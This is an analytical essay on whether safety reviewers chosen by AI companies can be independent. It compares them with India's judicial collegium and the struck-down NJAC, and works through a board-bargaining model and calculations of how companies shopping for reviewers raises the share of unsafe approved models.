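# Can safety reviewers chosen by an AI company be independent? The evidence, including India's system of judges choosing judges

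## How India's judges choose judges, and how AI companies choose their overseers

Since 1993, a group of senior judges called the collegium has in effect chosen the judges of India's higher courts. It consists of the Chief Justice of India and the most senior judges of the Supreme Court. They recommend people for the Supreme Court and for the High Courts, the highest courts of the Indian states. The government makes the formal appointments but can appoint only people the collegium has recommended. Critics accuse the collegium of secrecy and of favouring relatives. Its defenders can point to the 1970s, when ministers made the final decision on appointments and used that power against judges who had ruled against them.

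Some companies that build advanced AI have an arrangement that looks similar. They have set up boards, trusts and outside reviews to check whether their models are safe, and they choose, or help to choose, the people who do the checking. Suppose a committee of such a company's board can block the release of a new model, and the committee approves it. An outsider should learn very little from the approval if the company picked members it expected to agree, but a good deal if it picked people who would have refused a dangerous model and could have enforced the refusal. The approval looks the same in both cases, so the outsider has to ask how the members got their seats and what would have happened if they had refused.

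India has faced a version of this problem for more than thirty years, much longer than any AI company has, though the two versions may not be the same.

### Who sits in the collegium

India has two collegiums, as the legal scholar Rangin Pallav Tripathy points out in *Unveiling India's Supreme Court Collegium* (2023). The Chief Justice sits with the four most senior judges for posts on the Supreme Court, but with only the two most senior for posts on the High Courts. Between October 2017 and March 2021, the group of three recommended 342 people for the High Courts, while the group of five recommended 17 for the Supreme Court. More than 96 per cent of Supreme Court judges come from the High Courts, so the three largely decide whom the five can later choose from. They can do this by delaying appointments as well as by refusing them, because seniority among High Court judges runs from the date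 of appointment, and a judge appointed late stays junior to those appointed earlier.

The collegium consists of the Chief Justice and the four next most senior judges of the Supreme Court, who join by seniority rather than by a vote. Because judges retire at 65, membership depends a good deal on when each judge was appointed and when more senior judges retire. Four judges joined the court on the same day in December 1998. One later spent 1,088 days in the collegium and another spent 279. The other two never joined it because neither was senior enough when a place opened.

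When the collegium recommends someone for the court, its members can usually tell whether that person will one day join the collegium or become chief justice, because they decide who is appointed and when. Using only the judges appointed by September 2021, Tripathy could identify future chief justices as far ahead as 2028.

By a separate convention, the outgoing Chief Justice recommends a successor, who should be the most senior judge fit for the office.

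### The path of a name

In May 2025 the Supreme Court of India put a description of the whole process online and announced it in its *Press Release dated May 5, 2025*. Its slides on High Court posts, *Appointment of Judges of the High Courts* (2025), show how a candidate's name passes from the state to the President.

The Chief Justice of the High Court and its two most senior judges first draw up a list of candidates, after consulting colleagues and leading lawyers. Two thirds of the posts go to practising lawyers and one third to judges from the lower courts. A lawyer should normally be between 45 and 55 and should have earned an average of at least 700,000 rupees a year over the previous five years. Candidates whose relatives practise in the same High Court, or in a court below it, have to sign an undertaking.

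The list then goes to the Chief Minister, who heads the state government and can ask the state's intelligence branch about the candidates. Next it goes to the Governor, and then to the law minister in Delhi. If the state sends no comments within six weeks, it is treated as having nothing to add. The law minister adds the national government's views and a report from the Intelligence Bureau, the domestic intelligence agency, and sends everything to the Chief Justice of India.

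The collegium considers the names only at this stage. Its members consult Supreme Court judges who know that High Court. They also make their own inquiries and interview the candidates. They send the names they approve to the law minister, who submits them to the Prime Minister. The Prime Minister then advises the President, who appoints the judges.

So the government examines the candidates closely before the collegium decides. The slides include samples of what officials write at that stage. In one, officials object that some candidates are too young, that most have few reported judgments, that the list includes no women, and that a required undertaking about lawyer relatives is missing. They want the whole list sent back to the High Court.

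The route to the Supreme Court is shorter. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Appointment of Chief Justice and Judges of the Supreme Court* (2025), the five judges consult the most senior Supreme Court judge from the candidate's High Court, pass a resolution, and send the name through the law minister and the Prime Minister to the President. Bar and Bench's *Collegium recommends 3 new judges for Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the collegium recommended the chief justices of the Gujarat, Delhi and Telangana High Courts on 28 September 2026, when the Supreme Court had 34 of a possible 38 judges.

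The government can also send a name back, with its reasons, if it finds the recommendation unsuitable or against the public interest. The collegium may then drop the name or repeat it, which Indian lawyers call reiteration. Under the court's own rulings, a reiteration binds the government, at least when the judges are unanimous. If some of the judges who made the recommendation have since retired, their successors in the collegium replace them, so that the number of judges considering the government's reasons matches the number who made the original choice.

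The Memorandum of Procedure sets out these steps. The government told India's Parliament that the document dates from 1998 and is based on the court's rulings of 1993 and 1998.

The government has not always promptly appointed candidates whose names the collegium reiterated. In the Supreme Court of India's *M/s. PLR Projects Pvt. Ltd. Versus Mahanadi Coalfields Ltd. & Ors* (2021), three judges wrote that the appointment should follow within three to four weeks of a reiteration. The same order records six candidates whose names the collegium had reiterated but whom the government had still not appointed, while 416 of the 1,080 High Court posts were vacant. In November 2022, a lawyer told the court that one reiterated candidate, Jaytosh Majumdar, had died while his appointment was pending, and the court noted this in its order (Supreme Court of India, 2022).

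Accounts of the government's power over appointments differ. Tripathy calls the executive a passive participant, while the International Commission of Jurists, a Geneva-based body of judges and lawyers, finds in *Judicial Independence in India* (2025) that the government has an effective veto. Each seems right about a different part of the process. The government cannot put its own candidate on the bench. It told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament, that only people whom the collegium has recommended become High Court judges. But the government can leave a chosen candidate waiting, and the court has not found a reliable way to prevent this.

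### How the judges got the power

Under Article 124 of India's constitution, the President appoints Supreme Court judges on ministers' advice, after "consultation" with the Chief Justice and any other judges the President thinks it necessary to consult. The constitution does not mention a collegium. Its drafters considered requiring the Chief Justice's agreement but decided against it. This made little difference for two decades, because ministers usually appointed people the Chief Justice had agreed to.

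*The Collegium Vs The Njac* (Nahvi and Sharma, 2023) describes how that understanding broke down. In 1973 the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to six, that Parliament could not amend away the constitution's "basic structure". Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government responded by making A.N. Ray Chief Justice, passing over three more senior judges. The three, who had often ruled against the government, resigned.

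Two years later the government declared a state of emergency and jailed its opponents. When High Courts ruled for the prisoners, the government transferred 16 High Court judges to other states without their consent and leaked a list of 56 judges whom it had moved or proposed to move. The power of transfer had been used very little until then, according to *Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court of India's 2015 ruling that struck down a mixed appointments commission meant to replace the collegium. In January 1977 the government passed over H.R. Khanna for Chief Justice. He had been the only Supreme Court judge to dissent when the court refused to protect people held without lawful grounds.

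None of this required the government to bribe or threaten anyone. It had the power to promote and to transfer, and it used both.

Three rulings followed, known as the First, Second and Third Judges Cases, which dealt largely with the meaning of "consultation". In 1981 the court held that ministers had to hear the Chief Justice's opinion but did not have to follow it. In 1993 a bench of nine judges reversed this. It held that no one could be appointed to the higher courts against the Chief Justice's opinion, and that the Chief Justice had to form that opinion with the two most senior colleagues. In 1998, answering questions from the President, the court enlarged this group, known as the collegium, to five for Supreme Court posts and kept it at three for the High Courts. It also confirmed that the government must appoint a candidate if the collegium unanimously repeats its recommendation.

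The Supreme Court of India's *Special Reference Case 1 of 1998* (1998) quotes the 1993 majority at length and argues that senior judges should choose because they have read the candidates' judgments on appeal and so are "best fitted" to compare them. That is plausible, but it is senior judges' opinion of their own merits, and they took a power that the constitution's drafters had declined to give to the Chief Justice.

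### Who picks whom at AI companies

AI companies use at least three arrangements, and each has a different answer to the question of who does the picking.

One is a committee of the company's own board, such as the Safety and Security Committee that the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, formed in May 2024. According to the announcement by OpenAI (2024), its first members included four directors, one of them the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five of the company's technical leaders. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. By September 2026 the committee, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, had the final say on releasing new models, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

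That month, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control, joined the committee. He said publicly as he joined that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing that control to an acceptable level. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) added that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment shows that a company can pick a critic, but outsiders still have to work out whether the critic can do anything once inside.

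Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with up to five trustees, who hold no shares in the company and elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic said in its original announcement that its board had chosen the first trustees after a year-long search, and that the trustees would elect their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Christiano was among the first five trustees, which suggests the pool of candidates is small.

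The last arrangement is the external evaluator, an outside organisation that a company hires or invites to test its models or review its safety claims. METR, for example, helped investigate what OpenAI staff call the Hugging Face incident. Its technical contact at OpenAI was an employee, Tomek Korbak. OpenAI later dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Wang and Balesni, from its safety staff. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three's letter of October 2026 to the safety committee and two other oversight groups, argues that such dismissals weaken outside accountability. They have a personal stake in that argument because it concerns their own dismissal. Whether or not they are right, an evaluator in METR's position gets much of its information through people who work for the company under review.

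### Two forms of selection

Selection by the overseen, in which a person or company chooses who will check it, differs from a self-renewing body, whose sitting members choose its new members. The two need not fail in the same way, though people tend to confuse them because both exclude outsiders from the choice. A company that chooses its own checker has a motive to choose a lenient one. Members who choose their successors may not want leniency but may still fill the seats with friends, relatives and people who think as they do.

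The collegium indirectly chooses its own future members, because it selects Supreme Court judges and some of them later join it by seniority. For the most part, though, those whom the courts oversee do not choose the judges. Much of the higher courts' work is checking the government, which does not choose the judges, although it came much closer to doing so before 1993. An AI company that appoints its own safety reviewers is therefore structurally closer to the Indian government of the 1970s than to the collegium, which the judges created to get away from government selection.

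India's system most closely resembles an AI company choosing its own overseers when judges discipline other judges. Only Parliament can remove a judge of the higher courts, and it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. In 1993 a motion to remove V. Ramaswami, a Supreme Court judge, failed after the ruling Congress party quietly told its members not to vote. The judiciary handles nearly everything else through an in-house procedure under the Chief Justice, which the International Commission of Jurists criticises for having no basis in statute and no written standard of misconduct. This means the judiciary chooses who investigates complaints against its own members.

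The company arrangements are also hard to classify. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees of the company's trust, which was selection by the overseen, but the trust became self-renewing once the trustees began choosing new trustees themselves. An external evaluator hired by the company is the clearest case of selection by the overseen. The classification of OpenAI's committee depends on whom it is meant to oversee. If it is meant to watch the managers, then the board that appoints it is doing what boards ordinarily do, but if it is meant to protect the public from OpenAI, then OpenAI has chosen its own overseer.

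### Five parts of independence

An overseer's independence depends partly on who chose them. For judges, the UN Human Rights Committee, which the International Commission of Jurists quotes as the authority, also lists tenure, pay, promotion, transfer and dismissal. Company reviewers also need information and the power to act, which judges largely have by law but reviewers may not have. The five parts of independence are therefore appointment, tenure and removal, money, information, and power to act.

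Appointment covers who chooses the overseer, from which pool, and by what criteria.

Tenure and removal covers how long the overseer serves and who can cut that term short or decline to renew it. A Supreme Court judge in India is very secure, serving until 65 and removable only through Parliament. A trustee with a one-year term is much less secure, even if fellow trustees rather than the company decide whether to renew it. Transfers, such as those of the 16 High Court judges, also belong under this heading.

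Money means what the overseer earns, who pays it, and what the overseer can hope for afterwards. India's constitution bars retired Supreme Court judges from arguing cases in any Indian court, which makes a government post after retirement worth more to them. The International Commission of Jurists warns that the prospect of such posts gives ministers indirect influence over judges still in office. An evaluator who hopes for another contract from the same company is in a similar position.

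Information means what an overseer can find out without permission from those it oversees. Courts can order people to produce documents and answer questions. An external evaluator generally has access only to the models, records and staff that the company allows.

An overseer's power to act determines what happens when it says no. OpenAI's committee could only advise in 2024 but could stop a release by 2026, which is a large change even if its membership stayed the same. An evaluator without that power can refuse to endorse a model, or publish its objections if its agreement with the company allows, but the company can still release the model. Formal power doesn't guarantee results either, since the collegium had the law on its side when it reiterated those six names, and the six were still waiting.

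## Arguments and models of self-selection

The case for letting insiders choose rests largely on competence. The people best able to tell a good judge from a merely fluent one, or a sound safety test from one that only looks impressive, usually work in the same field. Outsiders who lack that knowledge often ask insiders for advice, so insiders still shape the choice, but less openly. The argument dates back at least to The Federalist No. 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution. The essay held that each branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, but it made an exception for judges, on the grounds that their work needs unusual qualifications and the best method of appointment is the one that secures them.

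Outside appointers also have their own interests. Indira Gandhi's government wanted judges who would uphold its policies. A ministry that picked an AI company's safety reviewers might want a national champion to release its models quickly, or want to punish a company that had criticised the ministry.

The weakness in this argument is that a company that can recognise a rigorous reviewer can also use that knowledge to avoid one. Insiders' knowledge helps the public only if the insiders want a rigorous overseer, and outsiders can check this only if they know what criteria the insiders used. In India, outsiders mostly do not know the criteria. The International Commission of Jurists names the lack of predetermined, objective criteria as a crucial weakness in how the country selects and transfers judges.

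### The commission that India's Supreme Court struck down

In 2014 India's Parliament tried to end the selection of judges by judges alone. It amended the constitution to create the National Judicial Appointments Commission (NJAC), and no member voted against the amendment. The commission was to recommend all appointments to the Supreme Court and the High Courts, as well as transfers between High Courts. The President would have to follow its recommendations.

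India's National Judicial Appointments Commission was to have six members: the Chief Justice of India as chair, the two next most senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". The Prime Minister, the Chief Justice and the leader of the opposition would nominate the eminent persons, one of whom had to be a woman or come from a minority or a historically disadvantaged group. The eminent persons would serve for three years and could not be nominated again.

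An accompanying Act let any two members of the commission veto a recommendation. A candidate therefore needed five of the six votes, including at least two from the three judges on the commission and at least two from the other three members.

On 16 October 2015 the Supreme Court voted four to one to strike down both the amendment and the Act, which restored the collegium. Justice Khehar wrote the main opinion in *Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association and another versus Union of India*. He found that the judges had too few seats on the commission, that the minister should not have had one, and that the law did not say who counted as an eminent person for the remaining seats.

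The Attorney General had argued that the judges kept control because any two of them could block an unworthy candidate. Khehar replied that they must also be able to secure the appointment of a worthy one, which they could not do under the commission. The two eminent persons could reject someone whom all three judges and the law minister supported, and the Attorney General expected these two to be lay people, perhaps with no legal training. Khehar called this "obnoxious" to the primacy of the judges. He also noted that the commission's supporters disagreed about who the two would be, since counsel for the state of Maharashtra expected eminent lawyers, jurists or retired judges.

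Khehar's other main argument drew on psychology. He cited research on reciprocity, the tendency to feel bound to return a favour, and an article by the law professor Laura Little on the gratitude that American federal judges may feel towards the politicians who nominated and confirmed them. A High Court seat is a very large favour, so a judge who got one with a minister's help might feel indebted to the government, which is a party to a large share of the cases in these courts, from tax disputes to criminal charges against politicians. The court had already held, in a case about a tax tribunal, that a party to litigation cannot help select the people who will decide it.

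This argument is more persuasive than the one about primacy, but it also applies to the collegium, and Khehar didn't take it that far. People feel grateful to whoever does them a favour, and a judge selected by the collegium owes the post to senior judges. That gratitude probably matters little when a citizen sues the government, but it may matter a good deal when a junior judge has to disagree with a senior one or look into a complaint against one.

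An AI company is a party to every review of its own models, just as the government was a party to every case before the tax tribunal. By Khehar's reasoning, the company should have no part in the final choice of reviewer. The ruling that left India's judges in charge of appointments is therefore a poor precedent for a company that wants to choose its own reviewers.

### A court ruling on its own power

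The judges who decided the case had an interest in it, because they were ruling on a law that took power away from senior judges. Khehar was a member of the collegium, and Fali Nariman, a senior lawyer appearing against the commission, asked him to step aside for that reason. Another judge, Anil Dave, had already left the bench after the new law made him a member of the commission.

Khehar stayed on the bench, after telling the Chief Justice that he would take no part in the five-member collegium until the case was over. Justices Chelameswar and Goel gave two reasons for rejecting the objection. They wrote that any Supreme Court judge might be consulted about an appointment, so the objection would disqualify the whole court. They also noted that the government, which stood to lose from any bias, had no complaint. Both are fair legal points. They also show how hard it is to find a neutral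 judge of a body that chooses its own members when that body is the country's highest court, and one litigant suggested a referendum.

Nariman had argued and won the 1993 case that gave judges the power to choose judges, and he later wrote in his autobiography that he had lived to regret it. In 2015 he told the court that he did not oppose changing the system but preferred a different design, which a government-appointed review of the constitution had recommended in 2002. Its five members would have been three judges, the law minister and one eminent person.

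### Chelameswar's dissent

Chelameswar was the only judge who would have upheld the amendment. He agreed with the majority that judicial independence is part of the constitution's basic structure and that Parliament therefore could not abolish it, but he disagreed that it required judges to have the last word on appointments.

Chelameswar explained the difference with the voting age. Elections by adult suffrage are part of Indian democracy, and the constitution sets the voting age at 18. If Parliament raised it for a good reason, India would probably still be a democracy, as it was when the age was 21, until the late 1980s. More than one rule can serve the same basic principle. For Chelameswar, the principle was that the government should not have absolute power to choose judges. He thought the commission respected it, because the minister had one vote in six and two judges could stop any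 candidate.

He also doubted that judges alone could be trusted to protect liberty. His examples included the court's refusal, during the emergency of the 1970s, to protect people held without lawful grounds. But that example also supports the case for judges choosing judges. Ministers had the final say over appointments when the judges in that case were appointed, and the government later passed over the one who dissented for Chief Justice, which is roughly what Khehar feared.

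Chelameswar is more convincing on the collegium's secrecy. He wrote that even Supreme Court judges could not see its records unless they became Chief Justice. He quoted a retired colleague, Ruma Pal, as saying that members sometimes reached consensus by trading one appointment for another. Outsiders on the commission might have made such trades harder, among the judges and between judges and ministers.

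He did see a danger that the Prime Minister and the leader of the opposition could strike a deal to each pick one of the eminent persons. He proposed that the nominating committee draw up three names for each seat and that all the judges of the Supreme Court vote on them.

### Does protection from government require judges to choose alone?

The veto rule is part of the answer, because any two members of the NJAC could have blocked a candidate. Two judges could have stopped the government from putting a loyalist on the bench. But a law minister with one sympathetic eminent person could have rejected every candidate with a record of ruling against the government, until the judges proposed someone milder. Over ten or twenty years, a power to refuse candidates shapes a court nearly as much as a power to choose them. Chelameswar wrote that the judges could carry a candidate only with the support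 of at least one other member. In fact they needed two, so he slightly overstated their power.

Khehar was therefore right that the commission left the judges exposed, but that does not mean judges must hold the power alone. The 2002 design would have given them three of the five seats, enough to approve a candidate under simple majority voting. Chelameswar's change would have given them a say over who held the two deciding seats. Either would have kept outsiders on the commission while making it much harder for a minister to block candidates. Even with no minister in the final decision, the government can still in effect refuse the collegium's candidates by leaving them waiting for years.

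Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion. The Attorney General described fifteen countries in which the executive takes part in judicial appointments, and said that none had lost an independent judiciary as a result. Khehar answered partly with a 2008 paper by Nuno Garoupa and Tom Ginsburg on judicial councils, the bodies that choose or discipline judges in many countries. He read it as showing a worldwide trend away from political control, but by his own summary it places these councils between full political control and judges managing their own affairs. Italy changed the make-up of its council in 2002 to give Parliament more influence. This supports mixed bodies such as the NJAC. Khehar finally relied on conditions in India, where he thought civil society had "not as yet sufficiently evolved" for politicians to share in the choice. His evidence was that successive governments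 had filled other public posts with favourites. That is a stronger reason to limit the role of ministers than to exclude everyone else who is not a judge.

Both sides also claimed the support of B.R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of the constitution. Khehar cited Ambedkar's fear of political pressure on appointments. The Caravan's *In Sua Causa* reports that Ambedkar would have preferred giving the executive a role over leaving appointments to a collegium of judges alone. The most accurate reading seems to be Chelameswar's, that the drafters refused to give unchecked power to ministers or to the Chief Justice and gave Parliament no role.

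*Tackling Corruption While Preserving Judicial Independence*, on the Global Anticorruption Blog, also defends the ruling. It argues that the NJAC had no way to break a tie, that a vague quorum rule might have let it meet without any judges, and that Parliament could have used a deadlock as an excuse to add a seventh member by ordinary law. But a tie would have meant rejection, because two votes against were enough to veto a candidate. It is also doubtful that Parliament could have added a seventh member by ordinary law, since the constitutional amendment itself fixed the membership. A stronger objection is that the two-member veto, the judges' main protection, appeared only in the ordinary Act, so a later government could have repealed it by a simple majority.

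Abeyratne (2015), in *Judicial Supremacy, not Independence, Upheld in NJAC Judgment*, argued that who selects judges matters little if the candidates lack the temperament to judge impartially, and that reformers should focus on improving the pool of candidates. This is partly right, and it applies to AI safety, where few people can test an advanced model well. But selectors also affect who is in the pool and how they behave. Lawyers who expect the collegium to ignore them may not want their names put forward, and evaluators who expect companies to avoid strict reviewers may decide not to be strict.

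### How a chief executive's bargaining power shapes the board

India's dispute was about whether the government should have a vote on who judges it. In companies, chief executives have long had an informal say, often a large one, in choosing the directors who are supposed to supervise them. Boards still sometimes dismiss chief executives, so this influence does not fill every board with friends who never object.

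*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) treats a board's independence as the outcome of an open or tacit bargain between the chief executive and the existing directors over who fills empty seats.

In the model, nobody knows at the start how able the chief executive is, and everybody revises their estimate as results come in. Directors can find out more by monitoring, but this takes effort and loses them goodwill, and less independent directors dislike it more. The directors want the company to do well, while the chief executive wants to keep the job and so prefers a board that does not monitor too closely.

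First, the company reports its results, and the directors compare their new estimate of the chief executive with what they could expect from a replacement. If the estimate is low enough, they dismiss the chief executive at once. Otherwise, the directors and the chief executive bargain over new directors. The resulting board decides how hard to monitor, and if it learns something bad enough, it replaces the chief executive.

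A chief executive's power in this bargain comes from seeming hard to replace. A simplified version with numbers shows why directors would give way. Let *m* be the amount by which the chief executive's estimated ability exceeds that of an average replacement. Suppose true ability is spread around the estimate in a bell curve, and measure everything in standard deviations of that curve. If monitoring reveals the truth, the board replaces anyone who turns out worse than the average replacement. Its expected gain from being able to do so is

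φ(*m*) − *m* × Φ(−*m*),

where φ(*m*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *m*, and Φ(−*m*) is the chance that the chief executive is in fact worse than the replacement. When the two look equally good, *m* is 0, the chance is 50%, and the gain is 0.40. When the chief executive looks one standard deviation better, the chance falls to 16% and the gain to 0.08. At two standard deviations they are about 2% and 0.008.

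In the model, directors who think highly of their chief executive expect to gain very little from monitoring, while the chief executive still gains some security from a more lenient board. The directors therefore have reason to concede a seat or two to keep someone they value. Supervision can weaken this way even if nobody is corrupt or lazy.

If this model is right, boards will become less independent the longer a chief executive stays, because those who stay mostly have good records. Companies will add more independent directors after poor results, and more independent boards will be quicker to dismiss a chief executive whose results are bad. Researchers have tested predictions like these on real companies, and their results appear with the other statistical evidence.

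A director's official label may not show how willing they are to ask hard questions, which is what matters in the model. Hermalin describes outside directors, in the usual sense, as people the firm does not employ, such as business school deans, prominent citizens or executives of other companies. A dean who joined the board at the chief executive's suggestion would therefore count as an outsider.

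The model needs some care when applied to AI safety, because its directors want the company to do well, which is roughly what shareholders want too, while safety overseers are supposed to protect people outside the company. A chief executive would bargain on a record of mostly successful products and rising revenue, which is weak evidence about whether the next AI model is safe. If Hermalin and Weisbach's model carries over, a company's safety oversight would tend to weaken after its greatest commercial successes, which may also be when its AI models are most capable. Hermalin and Weisbach did not study this case. Their model also does not fit the collegium very well, because it requires an outside party to the bargain with a reason to want weak supervision, and judges choosing their successors do not bargain with such a party.

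### Who is picked, what they hope for and what they are told

The bargain over seats concerns who gets picked, but choosing one's overseer can weaken oversight in two other ways. The three problems are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ.

A company that prefers lenient reviewers and can recognise them will appoint them. They may be completely honest afterwards, but they already hold views that suit the company. Changing their pay or contracts would do little about this, so someone other than the company would have to choose the reviewers.

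The hope of reappointment can influence even a strict reviewer. Suppose the next contract is worth $1 million, and failing an unsafe model would lower the reviewer's chance of getting it by 50 percentage points. Failing the model then costs the reviewer $500,000 on average. Suppose also that passing the model would do $3 million of damage to the reviewer's reputation if the mistake came to light, and that the chance of this is one in ten. Passing the model then costs $300,000 on average, so a reviewer who thought only of money would pass it. A single non-renewable term, which was the rule for the NJAC's eminent persons, removes this pressure, but it would not help if the reviewer hoped for a job at the company afterwards.

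Information is the most difficult of the three, because independence can reduce how much reviewers learn. Directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know. A chief executive who expects the board to respond to bad news by firing them has a reason to tell it less, and may be franker with a friendly board. Likewise, a strict outside reviewer who sees only what the company chooses to show may catch fewer problems than a sympathetic insider who hears everything. The outsider needs a right of access to documents and staff that does not depend on the company's goodwill.

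### A worked example of reviewer shopping

Reviewer shopping means seeking reviewers until one approves, or choosing one expected to approve. Its effects are easy to calculate in a simple case.

Suppose one new AI model in five is unsafe, and a reviewer passes 20% of unsafe models by mistake and 90% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe and 800 are safe, so the reviewer passes 40 unsafe models and 720 safe ones. About 5.3% of the 760 approved models are therefore unsafe, compared with 20% of all models before review.

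Any of the three effects above could make this figure wrong. If the company picks a more lenient reviewer, or the reviewer wants another contract, or the company holds back some test results, the share of unsafe models that pass might rise from 20% to 30%. The chance that an approved model is unsafe would then be 60 out of 780, or 7.7%. An outsider who saw only the approvals could not tell whether any of the three had happened, or which.

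Now suppose the company tries three reviewers and publishes any pass it gets. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make the next reviewer more or less likely to make it. An unsafe model fails all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, so it gets at least one pass with probability 0.488. A safe model fails all three with probability 0.001. About 98 unsafe models and 799 safe ones are now approved. The chance that an approved model is unsafe has doubled to about 10.9%, even though each reviewer is as careful as before.

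A company might seek second and third opinions in good faith, since the single reviewer wrongly failed 80 safe models and nearly all of them pass on a further review. The harm comes mostly from hiding the failures. Outsiders who saw only the pass, and believed there had been one review, would put the probability that the model was unsafe at 5.3%, but if they knew it had failed twice first, they could calculate that the probability was about 78%.

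Reviewers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because reviewers may run the same tests, share the same training or lack the same documents. If all three always reached the same verdict, shopping would achieve nothing and the risk would stay at 5.3%. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, the risk would be 8.3%. Shopping does the most damage when reviewers make different mistakes, and the risk would reach 13% if no two of them ever made the same one.

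Correlation between reviewers also makes the honest use of several reviewers less effective, as the table shows. If all three must pass a model and their errors are independent, only 0.3% of approved models are unsafe, but the company also has to hold back more than a quarter of its safe models. With half-shared verdicts, 3.1% of approved models are unsafe.

| Rule for approval | Unsafe models approved (of 200) | Safe models approved (of 800) | Chance that an approved model is unsafe |
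|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Any one of three, independent errors | 98 | 799 | 10.9% |
| Any one of three, verdict shared half the time | 69 | 760 | 8.3% |
| All three, independent errors | 2 | 583 | 0.3% |
| All three, verdict shared half the time | 21 | 652 | 3.1% |

All of this assumes that the company doesn't know in advance which reviewers are lenient. If it does know, it needs only one lenient reviewer. If that reviewer passes half of all unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, the chance that an approved model is unsafe is 12.2%, higher than after three independent tries. A rule requiring the company to publish every failed review would give outsiders no warning about any approved model, because each would have passed its only review.

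## What the numbers show about family ties and narrow recruitment in India's courts

Published figures allow a partial check of the accusation that India's collegium favours relatives. Estimates of the share of judges who are related to other judges range from about 5% to 30%, or 60% if lawyers in the family count as well. The estimates differ mostly because people counted different things.

### Four counts of judges' relatives

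In May 2025 the Supreme Court, then under Chief Justice Sanjiv Khanna, published a list of the 221 people its collegium had approved for High Court posts since November 2022. It was the court's first such list to show which candidates were related to a sitting or retired judge. Bar and Bench found 14 relatives, or 6.3%.

The court counted eight relations: father, mother, sister, brother and the four matching in-laws. A candidate whose grandfather, uncle, cousin, husband or wife was or had been a judge did not count as related. Nupur Bhati, one of the 221, joined the Rajasthan High Court, where her husband was already a judge.

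Khanna's successor, B.R. Gavai, released a second list as he left office in November 2025. According to The Leaflet's *93 of 129 names approved for HC appointments*, the collegium under Gavai approved 93 people, of whom the court marked 5 (5.4%) as relatives of judges. It did not mark Gavai's nephew, Raj Damodar Wakode, who was also among the 93, because nephews are not among the eight relations it counts. Adding him would raise the figure to 6.5%. Four of the five marked relatives were children of former Allahabad High Court judges, and all four were approved for that same court. The collegium approved 27 people for that court.

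The news site ThePrint used public records and sources in the courts to examine the family backgrounds of everyone on the bench. Its *Legal pedigree not just entrenched in SC* (2025) reports that at least 102 of 687 permanent High Court judges are related to a sitting or former judge, and another 117 come from families of lawyers. Together, these two groups make up about one in three permanent High Court judges. *Lineage runs deep in India's Supreme Court* (2025), also from ThePrint, reports that at least 10 of the Supreme Court's 33 judges are close relatives of former judges, and 10 more are children of lawyers.

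| Count | People covered | Ties counted | Related to a judge | Including lawyers' families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, May 2025 | 221 approved High Court candidates | Eight close relations | 14 (6.3%) | Not counted |
| Supreme Court, November 2025 | 93 approved High Court candidates | Eight close relations | 5 (5.4%) | Not counted |
| ThePrint, High Courts | 687 sitting judges | Any ties it could confirm | At least 102 (14.8%) | At least 219 (31.9%) |
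| ThePrint, Supreme Court | 33 sitting judges | Close relations it could confirm | At least 10 (30%) | At least 20 (61%) |

Lawyers in the family account for more than half of ThePrint's High Court figure. Without them it is 14.8%, still more than twice the court's 6.3%. Part of the remaining gap must come from ThePrint's wider range of relations, since its judges include at least three married couples. The rest may come from timing. ThePrint's judges joined the bench over many years, while the court's 221 candidates all won approval after late 2022, by which time collegiums may have become stricter. We can't tell from these figures whether timing explains the rest, because neither the court nor ThePrint checked the older judges for the court's eight relations.

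The official lists are also too short to show a trend. Relatives were 12 of the 170 people approved under Khanna's predecessor, D.Y. Chandrachud (7.1%), and 2 of the 51 approved under Khanna (3.9%). But even if the underlying rate had stayed at 7.1%, a group of 51 would include two or fewer relatives nearly 30% of the time.

ThePrint's two figures suggest that High Court judges with a judge in the family may be more likely than others to reach the Supreme Court. If both groups reached it at the same rate, about 5 of the 33 Supreme Court judges would have a judge in the family, but ThePrint found at least 10. Ten or more would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. The difference could also arise because reporters can trace the families of 33 prominent judges more thoroughly than those of 687.

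### What to compare 6.3% with

Whether 6.3% is high or low depends on the share of judges' relatives among the people the collegium could have chosen. Neither the court nor ThePrint has published that share.

The collegium's 221 candidates included 14 close relatives of judges. Whether relatives were over-represented depends on their share of eligible advocates. To illustrate, if that share were 0.5%, a collegium that ignored family would have picked about one relative, so relatives would be over-represented about thirteenfold. If the share were 2%, the expected number would be between four and five, and the over-representation about threefold. If it were 6%, the expected number would be about 13, close to the actual 14.

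The base rate also depends on who counts as eligible. Judges' relatives are probably a tiny share of all Indian advocates, but they are likely to be a larger share of the advocates a collegium considers, who are in their late forties with good incomes and a reputation in the High Court. This narrower group is the fairer comparison for testing whether the collegium favours relatives. But that comparison would not capture any help relatives had in getting into the group.

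Details of the rejected candidates would be more informative. High Courts sent up 406 names in the period of the first list, and the collegium approved 221 of them. If the 406 included 16 relatives, the collegium approved nearly nine in ten of them, against about half of the other candidates. If they included 40, it approved only about one in three, a lower rate than for the other candidates. The Supreme Court of India released details only of the proposals it had approved, so outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth. If an AI company disclosed which of its reviewers had ties to its staff, readers would face the same difficulty unless it also explained which ties it had counted and whom it had turned down.

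Even the full list of 406 would cover only the later stage of selection. Any favouritism in how the High Courts chose names would already have affected which ones reached the collegium in Delhi.

### Favour, ability and a head start

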